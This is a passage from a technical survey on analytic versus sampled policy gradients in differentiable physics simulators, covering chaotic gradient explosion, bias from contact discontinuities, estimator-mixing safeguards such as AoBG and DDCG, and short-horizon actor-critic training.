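Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues (2018) called this problem the "curse of chaos" in *PIPPS*. Their task was to swing up a pole attached to a moving cart and then balance it. They simulated the dynamics with a learned probabilistic model, in rollouts of three seconds, or 30 steps. They changed the policy's weights gradually along one random direction and estimated the gradient from 1,000 rollouts at each point.

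The analytic gradient was accurate at one end of this line, but at the other its variance was about 400,000 times larger, and a usable estimate would have required about 400 million rollouts. Over 30 steps, the gradient's magnitude would need to grow only about 24% more per step to produce that difference in variance.

Two measurements suggest that the objective itself was not that rough. A sampled gradient, which used the randomness in the model's predictions as its noise, stayed accurate along the whole line. Finite differences with steps large enough to skip over the fine ripples gave matching values. Parmas and colleagues concluded that the true objective was smooth and that the directions of the analytic gradients had become essentially random. Clipping a random gradient shortens the step without improving its direction.

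Their training results were less extreme. With moderate noise and a cost based on the pole's angle, training with the analytic gradient succeeded on the cart-pole task in 74% of experiments, compared with 96% for the sampled gradient. On a unicycle-balancing task with little noise, the analytic gradient did better, succeeding in 80% of experiments, compared with 47% for the sampled one. Gradients explode in some regions of weight space, but training doesn't always enter them.

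Metz and colleagues studied Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, in the Brax engine. With the random numbers fixed, the loss varied smoothly with the policy's weights over a few steps but became very jagged over longer rollouts. Averaging over random seeds smoothed the loss considerably, but the variance of the analytic gradient still grew exponentially with the length of the rollout. Training by backpropagating through 400 steps failed completely despite an extensive search over settings, while PPO learned the task easily.

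Metz and colleagues also measured the Jacobians directly. With randomly initialised policy weights, many eigenvalues were larger than 1, and the largest eigenvalue of the accumulated product grew exponentially. When they multiplied the same weights by 0.01, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradient didn't explode. Both cases used the same physics engine, Brax, so the policy made the difference. The exact growth rates are less certain, because Zhong and colleagues found a year later that Brax returned wrong derivatives for a simple bounce.

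Gradients can explode even without contact. Suh and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end that form a classic chaotic system. They differentiated the squared distance between its final position and a target with respect to its starting position. As the horizon grew, the variance of the analytic gradient overtook that of the sampled gradient. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) contrasts the double pendulum's fractal objective, which has detail at every scale, with the non-fractal objective of a single pendulum.

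### Rare extreme gradients on a humanoid

In late 2026, Lu and Chen published measurements that distinguish typical gradients from extreme ones. They trained a simulated Unitree G1 to imitate recorded human motion and logged the gradient with respect to each action in each rollout. They used SHAC (short-horizon actor-critic), which backpropagates through short windows and uses a critic to estimate the rewards after each window. Each window had 32 steps, or 0.64 seconds. SHAC's published code stops training if the norm of the policy gradient exceeds 10⁶.

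Every run hit this limit. The three main runs on NablaEngine lasted 746 to 1,568 updates, or less than four minutes, and scored about 0.38, where 1 is perfect tracking. In three further runs with detailed logging, the median, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of the gradient norms stayed flat until training stopped. But in the final update of each run, the largest norm was between 2.2 × 10⁹ and 1.8 × 10¹⁰ times the median.

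One such sample is enough to ruin an update. Each batch contained 131,072 samples, so a sample whose gradient is 2.2 billion times the median adds about 17,000 times the median to the batch average. If the program rescales the whole batch to a safe size, the other samples' contributions shrink to almost nothing.

The older experiments couldn't have revealed this pattern from variance alone. A batch of 131,072 samples in which one is 2.2 × 10⁹ and the others are about 1 has a variance of about 3.7 × 10¹³, and so does a batch in which every sample has a magnitude of about 6 million and a random sign. Limiting the extreme sample makes almost all of the first batch usable, but the second batch is useless.

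Lu and Chen's results weaken the claim that exploding variance makes the gradient as a whole uninformative. When they let SHAC continue past the limit with clipped gradients, it scored 0.820 after three hours, so the ordinary samples must have contained a useful signal.

But the extremes still grew with the length of the chain. Over 32 steps, the 99.9th percentile grew several-fold relative to the median, and the largest SHAC sample grew by eight to nine orders of magnitude. With the same policy, gradients through a neural network trained to predict the robot's motion grew similarly. Lu and Chen conclude that long chains of Jacobians cause this growth, and that contact is only part of the explanation. *Gradient-Based Co-Design of Systems and Reinforcement Learning Policies with Differentiable Simulators* (2026) also attributes exploding and vanishing gradients, and variance that grows with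 the horizon, to long products of Jacobians.

The conditions of the G1 experiment also favoured analytic gradients. Its windows were less than a tenth as long as the 400-step rollouts that failed on Ant. The reward compares the robot with the reference motion at every step, so a gradient doesn't have to be propagated through many steps to be useful. An episode ends if the height error exceeds 25 cm, which keeps rollouts close to the reference. The simulated motors act like damped springs that pull each joint towards a commanded angle, which probably also limits typical gradient growth. The median might not stay flat over hundreds of steps, or with an untrained policy on another robot.

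### When gradients do not explode

Many smooth motions amplify changes only slowly. If a body flies freely, a change of 1 metre per second in its velocity shifts its position by 0.02 metres in each 0.02-second step, or 4 metres after 200 steps. The derivative of position with respect to velocity grows in proportion to time rather than exponentially.

Collisions can change this quickly. Suppose a small ball hits a round post with a radius of 5 cm head-on and then travels 50 cm. If we shift its path sideways by a tiny distance δ, it hits the post where the surface faces a slightly different direction. The rebound turns by 2δ/(5 cm) radians, and after 50 cm the ball is about 21δ from its original path. Five such collisions multiply the shift by about 4 million. A flat wall doesn't have this effect, because it faces the same way everywhere. Metz and colleagues note that rigid-body simulations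 are often stable in regions without contact, although the double pendulum is an exception.

Damping removes some of the growth. If friction reduces a velocity by 10% per step, the effect of an initial change in velocity on later velocities soon disappears, but its effect on position remains. In the free-flight example, the position would settle 0.2 metres from where it would otherwise have been, so the derivative of position neither explodes nor vanishes.

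The policy can stabilise or destabilise the same physics. Take a system that amplifies deviations by 1.1 per step, and a policy that pushes back in proportion to the deviation:

sₜ₊₁ = 1.1sₜ + aₜ, aₜ = −ksₜ

The Jacobian of the whole loop is 1.1 − k. With k = 0, deviations grow by a factor of 1.9 × 10⁸ over 200 steps. With k = 0.3, the Jacobian is 0.8 and deviations die out. With k = 2.3, the policy overcorrects, the Jacobian is −1.2, and deviations grow faster than they would without control. Training changes k, so gradients may be stable at first and explode later, or the reverse. The Ant policy with tiny weights had stable gradients largely because it hardly reacted to anything, and such a policy is of little use for walking.

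In *Stabilizing Backpropagation Through Time to Learn Complex Physics*, Schnell and Thuerey (2024) attribute more of the problem to the policy. They argue that conservation laws and limits on how fast a physical state can change keep the derivatives through the simulator balanced, while repeated feedback through a neural network unbalances them. In their simplest example, the simulator only adds the action to the state, so its own Jacobian is always 1. With a policy a = θs, each step of the loop has a Jacobian of 1 + θ, so the gradient explodes or vanishes depending on θ.

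This explanation fits systems whose own physics is stable, but conservation laws don't guarantee stability. A frictionless double pendulum conserves energy, which limits how fast its rods can swing, but its motion is still chaotic, so two nearly identical swings can diverge quickly. For an unstable robot, feedback from the policy may be the only thing that keeps the gradient small.

### Plotting the growth

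The most informative test is to plot the median, the 99.9th percentile and the maximum of the per-sample gradient norms against the number of steps the gradient passes back through. We run the current policy with its usual noise from many starting states, and choose a single output, such as a fixed random combination of the final positions and velocities. One backward pass per rollout gives its gradient norms for every number of steps, because the gradient with respect to an action k steps before the end has passed back through those k steps. If the output were the full return, the gradients would also grow because earlier actions affect more rewards.

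The vertical axis should be logarithmic, so that exponential growth appears as a straight line. If the median rises tenfold every 24 steps, gradients typically grow by a factor of about 1.1 per step. The program should also count infinite and undefined gradients separately, since dropping them would hide the worst cases.

| Median | 99.9th percentile and maximum | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
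| Flat | Flat | No explosion over this horizon |
| Flat | Rising steeply | Rare events or a few unstable rollouts; limiting individual samples may be enough |
| Rising in a straight line | Rising at least as fast | Typical rollouts are unstable; the horizon has to be shorter |
| Falling in a straight line | Flat or falling | Early actions have little effect on the final state in most rollouts |

If only the maximum gradient rises, it helps to trace the gradient backwards through the worst rollout. A jump of several orders of magnitude in a single step points to a particular event, such as the near-contact between the feet that caused problems in NablaEngine, while steady growth over many steps points to an unstable motion, such as a fall.

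We can also test whether the gradients point in a consistent direction, which their norms don't show. To do this, we split the rollouts at random into two halves, average the policy gradient in each half, and compute the cosine of the angle between the two averages. A value near 0 means that the estimate is mostly noise. A value near 1 suggests that the estimate is reliable but doesn't prove it, because both halves may lack the same rare, large samples. As a separate check, we can use finite differences, as Parmas and colleagues did, by moving the weights a moderate distance along the estimated gradient and seeing whether the average return changes by the predicted amount.

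The number of samples limits what the plot can show. With 4,096 rollouts, only about four lie above the 99.9th percentile, so it takes around 100,000 to estimate that curve well, and the maximum is even harder to estimate. Lu and Chen's logged SHAC runs stopped after 326 to 8,361 updates, so the gradient that ended each run appeared only after 43 million to 1.1 billion samples. A test before training would almost certainly have missed it, so the program should log all three statistics at every update.

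## Handling collisions and friction: biased gradients and mixed estimators

In a chaotic system, analytic gradients are noisy but correct on average. Collisions and friction can make the average itself wrong. For example, a ball thrown slightly too low to clear a wall hits it and lands in a completely different place. The derivative of a single throw doesn't capture this jump in the landing point, so averaging over more throws doesn't correct the error. A training program has to detect this bias and use gradients estimated by sampling instead.

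### Zero gradient at a jump

Suppose the function f(x) equals 0 for negative x and 1 otherwise, and we add normal noise w with σ = 1 to x. At x = 0, the smoothed objective has a slope of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. But f is flat on both sides of the jump, so the analytic gradient of every sample is 0. Even a million samples would average 0, with zero variance.

To see why the analytic gradient misses the slope, we can raise x by a small amount ε while holding w fixed. The value of f changes only if w lies between −ε and 0, which has a probability of about 0.399ε. In those cases f rises by 1, a rate of 1/ε, so the average rate is about 0.399 however small ε is. But as ε shrinks, fewer samples contribute to that average. The analytic gradient lets ε shrink to zero for each sample before averaging, so no sample contributes. The slope of f can be described as an infinitely tall, infinitely narrow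 spike with an area of 1. Integrating over this spike gives the right answer, but Suh and colleagues point out that random samples never land on it.

The sampled gradient avoids this problem. With a baseline of ½, each sample is (f(w) − ½) · w, which equals |w|/2. The samples have a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.09, so averaging 100 of them gives the slope to within about 0.03.

Suh and colleagues prove that the sampled gradient remains correct on average when the dynamics or the reward contain jumps, as long as neither grows too fast. For the analytic gradient, they require dynamics without jumps and a differentiable reward. A jump in the reward, such as a bonus a drone earns only when it touches its landing pad, causes the same problem as a jump in the physics.

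### Steep ramps and empirical bias

Many simulators replace jumps with steep slopes. Suppose f now rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between x = −0.005 and x = 0.005. This ramp is continuous, so the analytic gradient is correct on average. Its slope is 100, and a sample lands on it with a probability of about 0.004. All other samples are 0. In batches of 100 samples, the results are as follows:

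| Samples on the ramp | Share of batches | Analytic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 |
| 1 | 27% | 1 |
| 2 or more | 6% | 2 or more |

The correct value is still 0.399, which no batch of this size can produce. In two out of three batches, every sample gives the same wrong value.

Suh and colleagues call this empirical bias. In their definition, a random estimate z has (β, Δ, S)-empirical bias if there is an event with probability at least 1 − β in which

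- the average of z differs from its true average by at least Δ, and
- every value of z lies within S of that wrong average.

A single sample from the ramp has β = 0.004, Δ = 0.399 and S = 0. When β is small, the true variance must be at least roughly Δ²/β. This is about 40 for the ramp, although two in three batches have a sample variance of 0. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the correct slope takes about 25,000 samples with the analytic estimator, or 57 with the sampled one.

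The term can mislead, since the estimator isn't biased in the statistical sense. Onoda and colleagues describe the same effect as variance that small batches underestimate. As the ramp narrows, its slope increases and the probability of a sample landing on it falls in proportion, so the average gradient stays at 0.399 while the variance grows without limit. At zero width, the variance suddenly drops to zero and the estimator becomes statistically biased.

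Less noise makes the ramp easier to find. With σ = 0.1, about 4% of samples land on it, and only 2% of batches of 100 miss it completely. But the policy then has to be closer to the jump before any sample reaches it.

Limiting extreme samples let SHAC continue training on the humanoid. On the ramp, doing the same would be harmful because the rare samples with a gradient of 100 contain the entire signal.

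### Five contact problems

Friction is one source of jumps. In the Coulomb model, a constant force opposes a sliding body's motion, so the force flips abruptly when the body reverses direction. Simulators often replace the flip with a ramp in velocity. A narrower ramp is more realistic, but samples are less likely to land on it. Geometry is another source, as with the ball that either clears the wall or hits it. Suh and colleagues note that adding a rounded dome to the top of the wall makes the landing point continuous, but still so sensitive that empirical bias remains.

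One study compared analytic gradients, sampled gradients and a mixture of the two on five small problems. The simplest is to choose the angle of a throw that maximises distance, with a wall in the way. Over part of the range, slightly changing the angle doesn't change the distance, so the analytic gradient is zero and optimisation that started there made no progress. Optimisation with the sampled gradient, helped by its noisy throws, found the best angle.

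The ball and pivoting bar, where the best throw is right next to a miss, show a more damaging failure. Throws that hit the bar have gradients pointing towards its edge, and throws that miss have zero gradient. The analytic average therefore points towards the edge even when many throws already miss. In the experiment, analytic gradients drove the aim past the edge, and more optimisation steps would not have brought it back. Sampled gradients settled on an aim safely inside the edge.

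In the pushing problem, a program chooses 200 forces to apply to one block so that it pushes a second block to a goal. The blocks touch through a damped spring. The analytic gradient did better with a spring constant of 10, but the sampled gradient did better with a constant of 1,000. The motion is continuous, and Suh and colleagues attribute the reversal to variance that increases with stiffness.

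In another problem, force applied to one body moves a second body through friction. The analytic gradient improved the result faster at first, but it did not account for the point where the second body slides off. Its results then worsened within a few iterations, while those from the sampled gradient kept improving.

Only the fifth problem, tennis, trains a policy that reacts to what it observes. A paddle has to bounce balls from different starting positions to a target. The policy is linear with 21 parameters, and each rollout lasts 200 steps. The simulator computes the time of impact, so the derivative of each bounce is correct. But this doesn't remove the discontinuity between hitting the ball and missing it, and the policy trained with analytic gradients missed many balls that the policy trained with sampled gradients returned.

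### Weighting by variance

Since each estimator does better in some situations, we can combine them. Let g₁ be the average analytic gradient and g₀ the average sampled gradient. The mixture is

g = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₀

with a weight α between 0 and 1. If the two estimates are independent and have variances v₁ and v₀, the variance of the mixture is α²v₁ + (1 − α)²v₀. Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives

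α = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

This is inverse-variance weighting, a standard result in statistics that Parmas and colleagues applied to policy gradients in 2018.

For the function x² at x = 1 with σ = 0.1, the variances were 0.04 for the analytic gradient and 8.15 for the sampled one, so the analytic weight is 8.15/8.19, or 0.995. For the rippled parabola at its highest frequency, the variances were 50 and 0.08, so the analytic weight is 0.0016. The formula therefore handles the exploding variance of chaotic systems well, and the mixture never has a higher variance than the lower-variance gradient alone.

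This weighting fails badly at a jump. The analytic samples from the step function are all 0, so their variance v₁ is 0 and α = 1, which puts all the weight on the incorrect analytic estimate.

On the ramp, the formula turns a noisy estimator into a biased one. When a batch misses the ramp, the measured variance is zero, so the program uses the analytic gradient and reports a slope of 0. When a sample hits the ramp, the measured variance is at least 100, so the program ignores the analytic gradient and reports about 0.399 from the sampled one. Over many batches, the mixture averages about 0.13, a third of the correct slope. Both gradients are correct on average, but the mixture is biased because the analytic gradient's weight depends on the same samples as the gradient itself, and is highest when they all miss the ramp and give a misleading slope of 0.

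### The AoBG safeguard

Suh and colleagues add a safeguard to this formula. Their method, the alpha-order batched gradient (AoBG), uses the sampled gradient to check the analytic one:

1. The program estimates g₁ and g₀ from separate sets of rollouts and calculates the inverse-variance weight α.
2. It measures the disagreement B = |g₁ − g₀|.
3. It calculates a bound ε on the error of g₀, which should hold with high probability.
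4. If αB is at most γ − ε, it keeps α. Otherwise it lowers α to (γ − ε)/B. If ε is already greater than γ, it sets α to 0.

The user chooses γ, the largest error to accept in the mixed gradient. Step 4 works because the mixture's error, which equals the error of g₀ plus α(g₁ − g₀), can't exceed ε + αB in size.

The bound ε comes from a concentration inequality:

ε = √(2vℓ/N) + 2Rℓ/(3N), with ℓ = log((d + 1)/δ)

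where N is the number of samples, v their average squared size, R the largest deviation of a sample from the mean, d the number of parameters, and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails. Normal noise has no largest deviation, so the method uses a guess for R based on the data. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't fully rigorous but report that it works well in simulation.

For the step function with 100 samples, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.16 and B is about 0.4. If γ = 0.2, the analytic weight drops from 1 to about 0.1 and the mixed estimate is about 0.36, close to the correct 0.399. If γ = 1, the safeguard has no effect, so the analytic weight stays at 1 and the estimate is 0.

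The same γ doesn't suit every function. For x² with 100 samples, the first term of ε alone is 0.95, so any γ below that discards the analytic gradient, even though it is by far the better estimator for this function. A γ large enough for x² is too large for the step function. With ten samples, ε for the step function rises to about 0.7, so a γ chosen for large batches may force α to 0 in small ones.

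In the five contact problems, AoBG avoided the failures of the analytic gradient. It was slightly faster than the sampled gradient on friction and tennis, and on pushing it favoured whichever estimator did better. These gains are modest for a method that needs rollouts for both estimators.

Onoda and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2026 using the original code. They had to choose a different γ for almost every task:

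| Task | Samples per gradient | Threshold γ |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and wall, measuring gradient error | 1,000 | 0.005 |
| Ball and wall, optimising the throw | 50 | 0.014 |
| Momentum transfer | 50 | 0.2 |
| Pushing, soft spring | 100 | 1,000 |
| Tennis | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Friction | 100 | 30,000 |
| Pushing, stiff spring | 10 | 10⁸ |

For stiff pushing, the paper's parameter list gives a γ of 10⁷ and the main text gives 10⁸, but either value effectively disables the safeguard. The values of γ vary partly because γ has the same units as the gradient, and these differ between tasks. But the best setting also changed within a task. With only three samples, soft pushing needed a γ above roughly 50,000, a value at which tennis performed poorly.

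### The DDCG test

Onoda and colleagues propose a different check, the discontinuity detection composite gradient (DDCG). It tests whether the analytic gradients can account for the variation in the returns, without using the noisy sampled gradient. If f is smooth and varies a lot between nearby samples, its slope must be noticeable or change from sample to sample. When the gradients are all close to zero but the values of f differ, f probably jumps between the samples.

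To make this precise, they approximate f by a quadratic function. The test is

v̂ + εᵥ ≥ 2(1 − c) · V/σ² − 2m²

where v̂ is the measured variance of the analytic gradients, εᵥ an allowance for sampling error in v̂, V the variance of the function values, and m the size of the average analytic gradient. The setting c, between 0 and 1, is the share of V that the quadratic approximation may fail to explain. The program then proceeds as follows:

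1. It draws a batch of samples and records their values and analytic gradients.
2. It computes both sides of the test.
3. If the inequality holds, it mixes the estimators with inverse-variance weights.
4. If the inequality fails, it uses only the sampled gradient.

The experiments on the contact problems all used c = 0.3. For x² at x = 1 with σ = 0.1, V is 0.0402 and m is 2, so the right-hand side is about −2.4. The left-hand side can't be negative, so the function passes. For the step function, V = 0.25 and m = 0, so the right-hand side is 0.35. If the allowance εᵥ is proportional to v̂, as in a standard confidence interval for a variance, the left-hand side is 0, so the step function fails and the program correctly switches to the sampled gradient. The ramp also fails if no sample lands on it. If one sample does, the ramp passes, but the measured variance of 100 already gives the analytic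 gradient almost no weight.

DDCG uses the variance of a single number, the return, which is easier to estimate than a gradient with many components. In a linear example with d parameters, Onoda and colleagues calculate that AoBG's check needs about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples as DDCG's to reach the same relative precision. In a simulation with 128 parameters, the measured factor was 65.5. This factor applies only to the precision of the checks, so DDCG won't necessarily train a policy 65 times faster.

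On the contact problems, DDCG matched or outperformed AoBG without tuning, and any c from 0.1 to 0.9 worked. The advantage was clearest with small batches. With ten samples on the ball-and-wall problem, AoBG stopped using analytic gradients, while DDCG still used them away from the jumps. With three samples on soft pushing, DDCG kept using the faster analytic gradient, while AoBG fell back on sampling. On tennis with 1,000 samples, both reached the same final performance.

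The test can still miss a jump that opposes the slope around it. Suppose f rises with slope 1 but drops by 3 at x = 0, and the noise has σ = 1. The smoothed objective has a slope of 1 − 3 × 0.399, or about −0.2, so x should decrease, but every analytic gradient sample is +1. The variance V is 0.86, and with c = 0.3 the right-hand side of the test is 1.4 × 0.86 − 2, or −0.8. The function therefore passes, and DDCG follows the analytic gradient in the wrong direction. Even the strictest setting, c = 0, misses this drop, although a drop of 4 would fail the test at c = 0.3. The momentum-transfer problem has the same shape, but DDCG succeeded there because the drop was large enough. In the ball-and-wall task, the test could detect the largest jump at any c below 1, but whether it could detect a milder one depended on c.

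### Separate weights for each step and motor

Mixing the analytic and sampled gradients with a single weight wastes information, because the analytic gradient is often much noisier for early actions than for late ones. Suppose a gradient has two components, one for an early action and one for a late action. The analytic and sampled variances are 50 and 0.08 for the early component, and 0.04 and 8.15 for the late component. The best single weight gives a total variance of 7.1, while the best separate weights give 0.12.

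Parmas and colleagues used this idea in an algorithm called total propagation. At each time step of the backward pass, it computes both estimators, weights each by the inverse of its variance, and passes the combined gradient to the previous step. A noisy analytic gradient therefore gets little weight before the Jacobians of earlier steps can amplify it. In some cases, this reduced the variance of the analytic gradient by a factor of a million.

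Onoda and colleagues use a simpler method, IVW-H, which simulates many copies of the robot in parallel. For each time step and each motor, it computes both gradients with respect to the policy's action and measures their variances across the copies. It mixes the two gradients with the usual formula and backpropagates the result through the policy network to get the gradient for the network's weights. Since the parallel copies already provide the samples, the method takes about as long as training with analytic gradients alone. Its developers expect full total propagation to work better where a simulator allows it, but consider it cumbersome to implement.

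IVW-H was tested on three simulated tasks: CartPole, the four-legged robot Ant, and the one-legged robot Hopper. Contact was made 10 times stiffer for Ant and 50 times stiffer for Hopper to provoke contact problems.

| Task | Outcome |
|---|---|
| CartPole, normal settings | Sampled gradients did worst; all other methods reached similar rewards |
| Ant, stiffened contact | IVW-H did best; one common weight and AoBG were about equal, and both single estimators struggled |
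| Hopper, stiffened contact | IVW-H did best, ahead of a common weight and AoBG; sampled gradients beat analytic ones |

AoBG generally did better on Ant and Hopper with larger thresholds, but none of those tested, from 10 to 10⁶, beat plain inverse-variance weighting. With normal contact, IVW-H performed as well as the common weight or slightly better.

### GIPPO and AGPO

Two other methods limit the influence of analytic gradients without averaging them with sampled ones. GIPPO, introduced in *Gradient Informed Proximal Policy Optimization* (Son, Zheng and colleagues, 2023), combines analytic gradients with PPO. It shifts each recorded action a small distance along the analytic gradient of its advantage, trains the policy to imitate the shifted actions, and then performs an ordinary PPO update. GIPPO reduces the shift if it distorts the distribution of actions too much, which suggests high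 variance; if the estimated return falls, which suggests bias; or if too many actions leave the range that PPO allows. Otherwise, it increases the shift.

GIPPO outperformed PPO on CartPole, Ant and Hopper with normal contact. On Ant and Hopper, analytic gradients alone did better still, because the PPO limits prevented GIPPO from using them fully. GIPPO's advantage was clearer in a traffic simulation in which a self-driving car controls the speed of the vehicles behind it, and lane changes cause abrupt jumps in the outcome. Analytic gradients alone worked with two or four lanes but did poorly with ten, while GIPPO did best in all three cases. With a single lane, mixing by variance learned faster than GIPPO. Son and colleagues could not test such mixing on the physics tasks because their simulator code did not support it. The later experiments with stiffened contact did include this comparison,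 and GIPPO matched a common inverse-variance weight on Ant but failed on Hopper.

*Adaptive-Gradient Policy Optimization* (2024) describes AGPO, which replaces the simulator's derivative with that of a Q-function when the variance of a batch of gradients indicates a rough transition. The Q-function is a learned estimate of the future return from a given state and action. The learned network smooths over jumps, so its gradient can contain information that the simulator's lacks. But variance is an unreliable way to detect the kind of jump considered here, because it stays low when none of the batch's samples land on a steep ramp.

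### Is bias or variance the practical obstacle?

Researchers disagree about whether bias or variance matters more in practice. Suh and colleagues suggest that empirical bias may explain why sampling-based methods solve contact tasks on which analytic gradients perform poorly. Georgiev, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Horizon Actor-Critic for Policy Learning in Contact-Rich Differentiable Simulators*, also emphasise bias, which they associate with stiff contact, long rollouts and small batches. By contrast, Zhang, Jin and Wang (2023), in *Adaptive Barrier Smoothing for First-Order Policy Gradient with Contact Dynamics*, argue that stiffness in complementarity-based contact makes the variance explode. *Reparameterization Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) likewise treats high-variance gradients as the main cause of unstable training.

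Some of this disagreement is about terminology. A steep ramp causes huge variance and, in a small batch, apparent bias. In practice, inverse-variance weighting is enough if the problem shows up in the program's own samples; otherwise, the program needs a separate check such as AoBG or DDCG.

The evidence for hidden bias comes from the ball-and-wall, momentum-transfer, friction and tennis tasks. In each, the outcome depends largely on a single event, such as whether a ball hits or misses. Onoda and colleagues, who favour variance as the explanation for failures on larger robots, reproduced the failures on these tasks and found that inverse-variance weighting failed too. For the ball and wall, they separated the analytic gradient's error into its parts and confirmed that bias dominated near the jumps. Discrete events also change the result in the ten-lane traffic task.

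The case that variance is the obstacle, rather than bias, rests on stiff pushing, Ant and Hopper. Onoda and colleagues expected to find bias in stiff pushing, but both AoBG and DDCG produced nearly the same weights as plain inverse-variance weighting. For Ant and Hopper, they argue that if hidden bias had been the obstacle, some setting of AoBG should have beaten inverse-variance weighting. But their own experiments show that AoBG detects bias poorly in small batches, which weakens this argument. DDCG would have been a better test, but they didn't run it on these robots. The simulator also models contact with springs, so contact stays continuous in many situations where a hard collision would cause a jump.

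Evidence from the humanoid robot G1 also suggests that the problem is variance rather than bias. Lu and Chen compared their simulator's exact gradients with those of a learned model along the same rollouts. The two pointed in similar directions for most samples, with a median cosine similarity of about 0.9. They differed mainly in the largest 0.1% of exact gradients, where the learned model's gradient was typically less than half as large. If the exact gradients had been missing important jumps, the smooth learned model might have had large gradients where the exact ones were close to zero. Instead, the exact gradients were also large wherever the learned model's were largest. This evidence is indirect because a learned model may also blur a jump until it is barely noticeable, and neither gradient was compared with one estimated by sampling.

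In another of Lu and Chen's experiments, correcting the derivative of motors at maximum force changed about 20% of the gradients for individual states but did not improve learning. Such inaccuracies evidently matter little for tracking a reference motion, where one badly placed foot rarely determines the whole return.

For walking and motion tracking, the evidence therefore supports treating variance as the main obstacle, and IVW-H is a sensible way to mix the estimators. Weighting by variance alone is risky for catching, hitting, grasping and other tasks where one contact can decide success. DDCG is the more practical safeguard because it needs little tuning, but its experiments optimized at most a few hundred parameters. None of these studies has yet shown that it works for a large neural network controlling a robot hand.

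## Stabilising training: short windows, smoothed contact and clipping

Mixing in sampled gradients is one way to deal with the high variance of analytic gradients in walking and motion tracking. Another is to use only analytic gradients but keep them from growing too large, by backpropagating through fewer steps, smoothing the contacts, or limiting the influence of individual samples. Each of these measures stabilises training but biases the gradient, so the best choice depends on where the extreme gradient values come from.

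### The short-horizon actor-critic

Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, introduced the short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC), on which most later methods build. For a window of h steps that starts in state s₀, the objective is

J = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) + γʰ V(sₕ)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to h − 1 and the critic V estimates the rewards after the window. Xu and colleagues used windows of 32 steps on tasks of up to 1,000 steps, with 64 simulated robots in parallel. One update works as follows:

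1. Each robot continues from the state in which its last window ended and runs the policy, with noise, for h steps. A robot that falls starts a new episode.
2. The program averages J over all robots and differentiates it with respect to the policy's weights. The chain rule goes through the rewards, the simulator and the critic.
3. The program changes the weights by one step of Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each weight to the size of recent gradients.
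4. The program computes a target value for every visited state and trains the critic to match these targets.
5. A second copy of the critic moves slightly towards the newly trained one. This slower copy supplies V in steps 2 and 4, so that the objective doesn't change abruptly.

The targets in step 4 combine several estimates of the return from a state. The estimate that looks k steps ahead is

Gₖ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

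As k grows, this estimate depends less on the critic's current predictions and more on rewards from a single noisy rollout. SHAC takes a weighted average of the estimates for every k that fits in the window, a method known as TD(λ).

Gradients never cross the boundary between two windows. An action gets credit for rewards after its window only through the term γʰ(∂V/∂s)(dsₕ/dθ), which contains the slope of the critic V. Adding a constant to V therefore doesn't change the policy gradient, but a critic with accurate values can still produce a wrong gradient if its slope is wrong. For example, an error of 0.01 sin(100s) in V never exceeds 0.01, but it can put the slope off by as much as 1.

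When Xu and colleagues removed the critic, the method failed to learn a reasonable policy on any of their four main tasks, because it did not account for rewards after the window. Plain backpropagation through 128 steps did little better. On the Ant task, it learned a policy that made the four-legged robot lean forward and stand still.

The critic also smooths the objective. Xu and colleagues varied a single weight of a trained humanoid policy and plotted the objective against it. The 1,000-step objective was jagged, with jumps where the robot fell and the episode ended early, and its gradient's norm exceeded 10⁶. The 32-step objective with a critic was smooth.

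### How long a window should be

A short window limits the growth of the gradient but relies more on the critic. If every reward is the same and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the critic supplies a fraction γʰ of the return for a window of h steps, which is 72% for 32 steps and 28% for 128. If the gradient grows by a factor of 1.1 per step, it grows about 21-fold over 32 steps and 200,000-fold over 128.

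Xu and colleagues tested six window lengths from 4 to 128 steps on Ant, with the same number of samples per update. Windows of 16 and 32 steps gave the best rewards. Georgiev and colleagues also varied SHAC's window on Ant and found that performance peaked near 28 steps, about the duration of one stride. They concluded that every task has an optimal window closely linked to the gait. The evidence for this link is weak because it comes from one robot. A balance between critic errors and noisy gradients would also produce a peak.

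Lu and Chen compared four window lengths on the Unitree G1 humanoid, training for 1.5 hours in each run. A perfect score is again 1.

| Window (steps) | Critic's share of a constant return | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 85% | All three runs diverged within minutes |
| 32 | 72% | One of four runs collapsed; the others scored 0.815 to 0.841 |
| 64 | 53% | 0.869 on average, with no collapse |
| 128 | 28% | 0.839 on average, with about half as many updates as at 64 |

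The short windows failed because the critic's predictions diverged. In a 16-step window, each target consists mostly of the critic's own earlier prediction, so an error can reinforce itself. The policy also moves towards states that the critic overrates, much as it might exploit errors in a simulator.

Training with the longest window was stable, and its score was probably lower because each update took more computing time. These runs also limited extreme samples individually, so computing time restricted the window length more than exploding gradients did. The best window would probably be shorter without that limit on samples.

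### AHAC: adapting the window to contact

Georgiev and colleagues developed the adaptive horizon actor-critic (AHAC) to keep windows away from stiff contact. They derived a bound on the difference between the analytic and the sampled gradient:

difference ≤ h · Bᵣ · Bπ · (½ + Bᶠʰ⁻¹)

Here Bᵣ, Bπ and Bᶠ are the greatest steepness of the reward, the policy and the dynamics, and the last term is Bᶠ raised to the power h − 1. For h = 32, that term is about 19 if Bᶠ = 1.1, but about 2 billion if Bᶠ = 2. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, but it shows why stiff contact is much more harmful in a long window.

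Their first version trains a single robot. It ends the window as soon as the norm of the simulator's Jacobian exceeds a threshold, which keeps the Jacobian of that stiff step out of the gradient. The critic estimates the rest of the return. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, this version earned a higher reward than SHAC with a fixed 32-step window.

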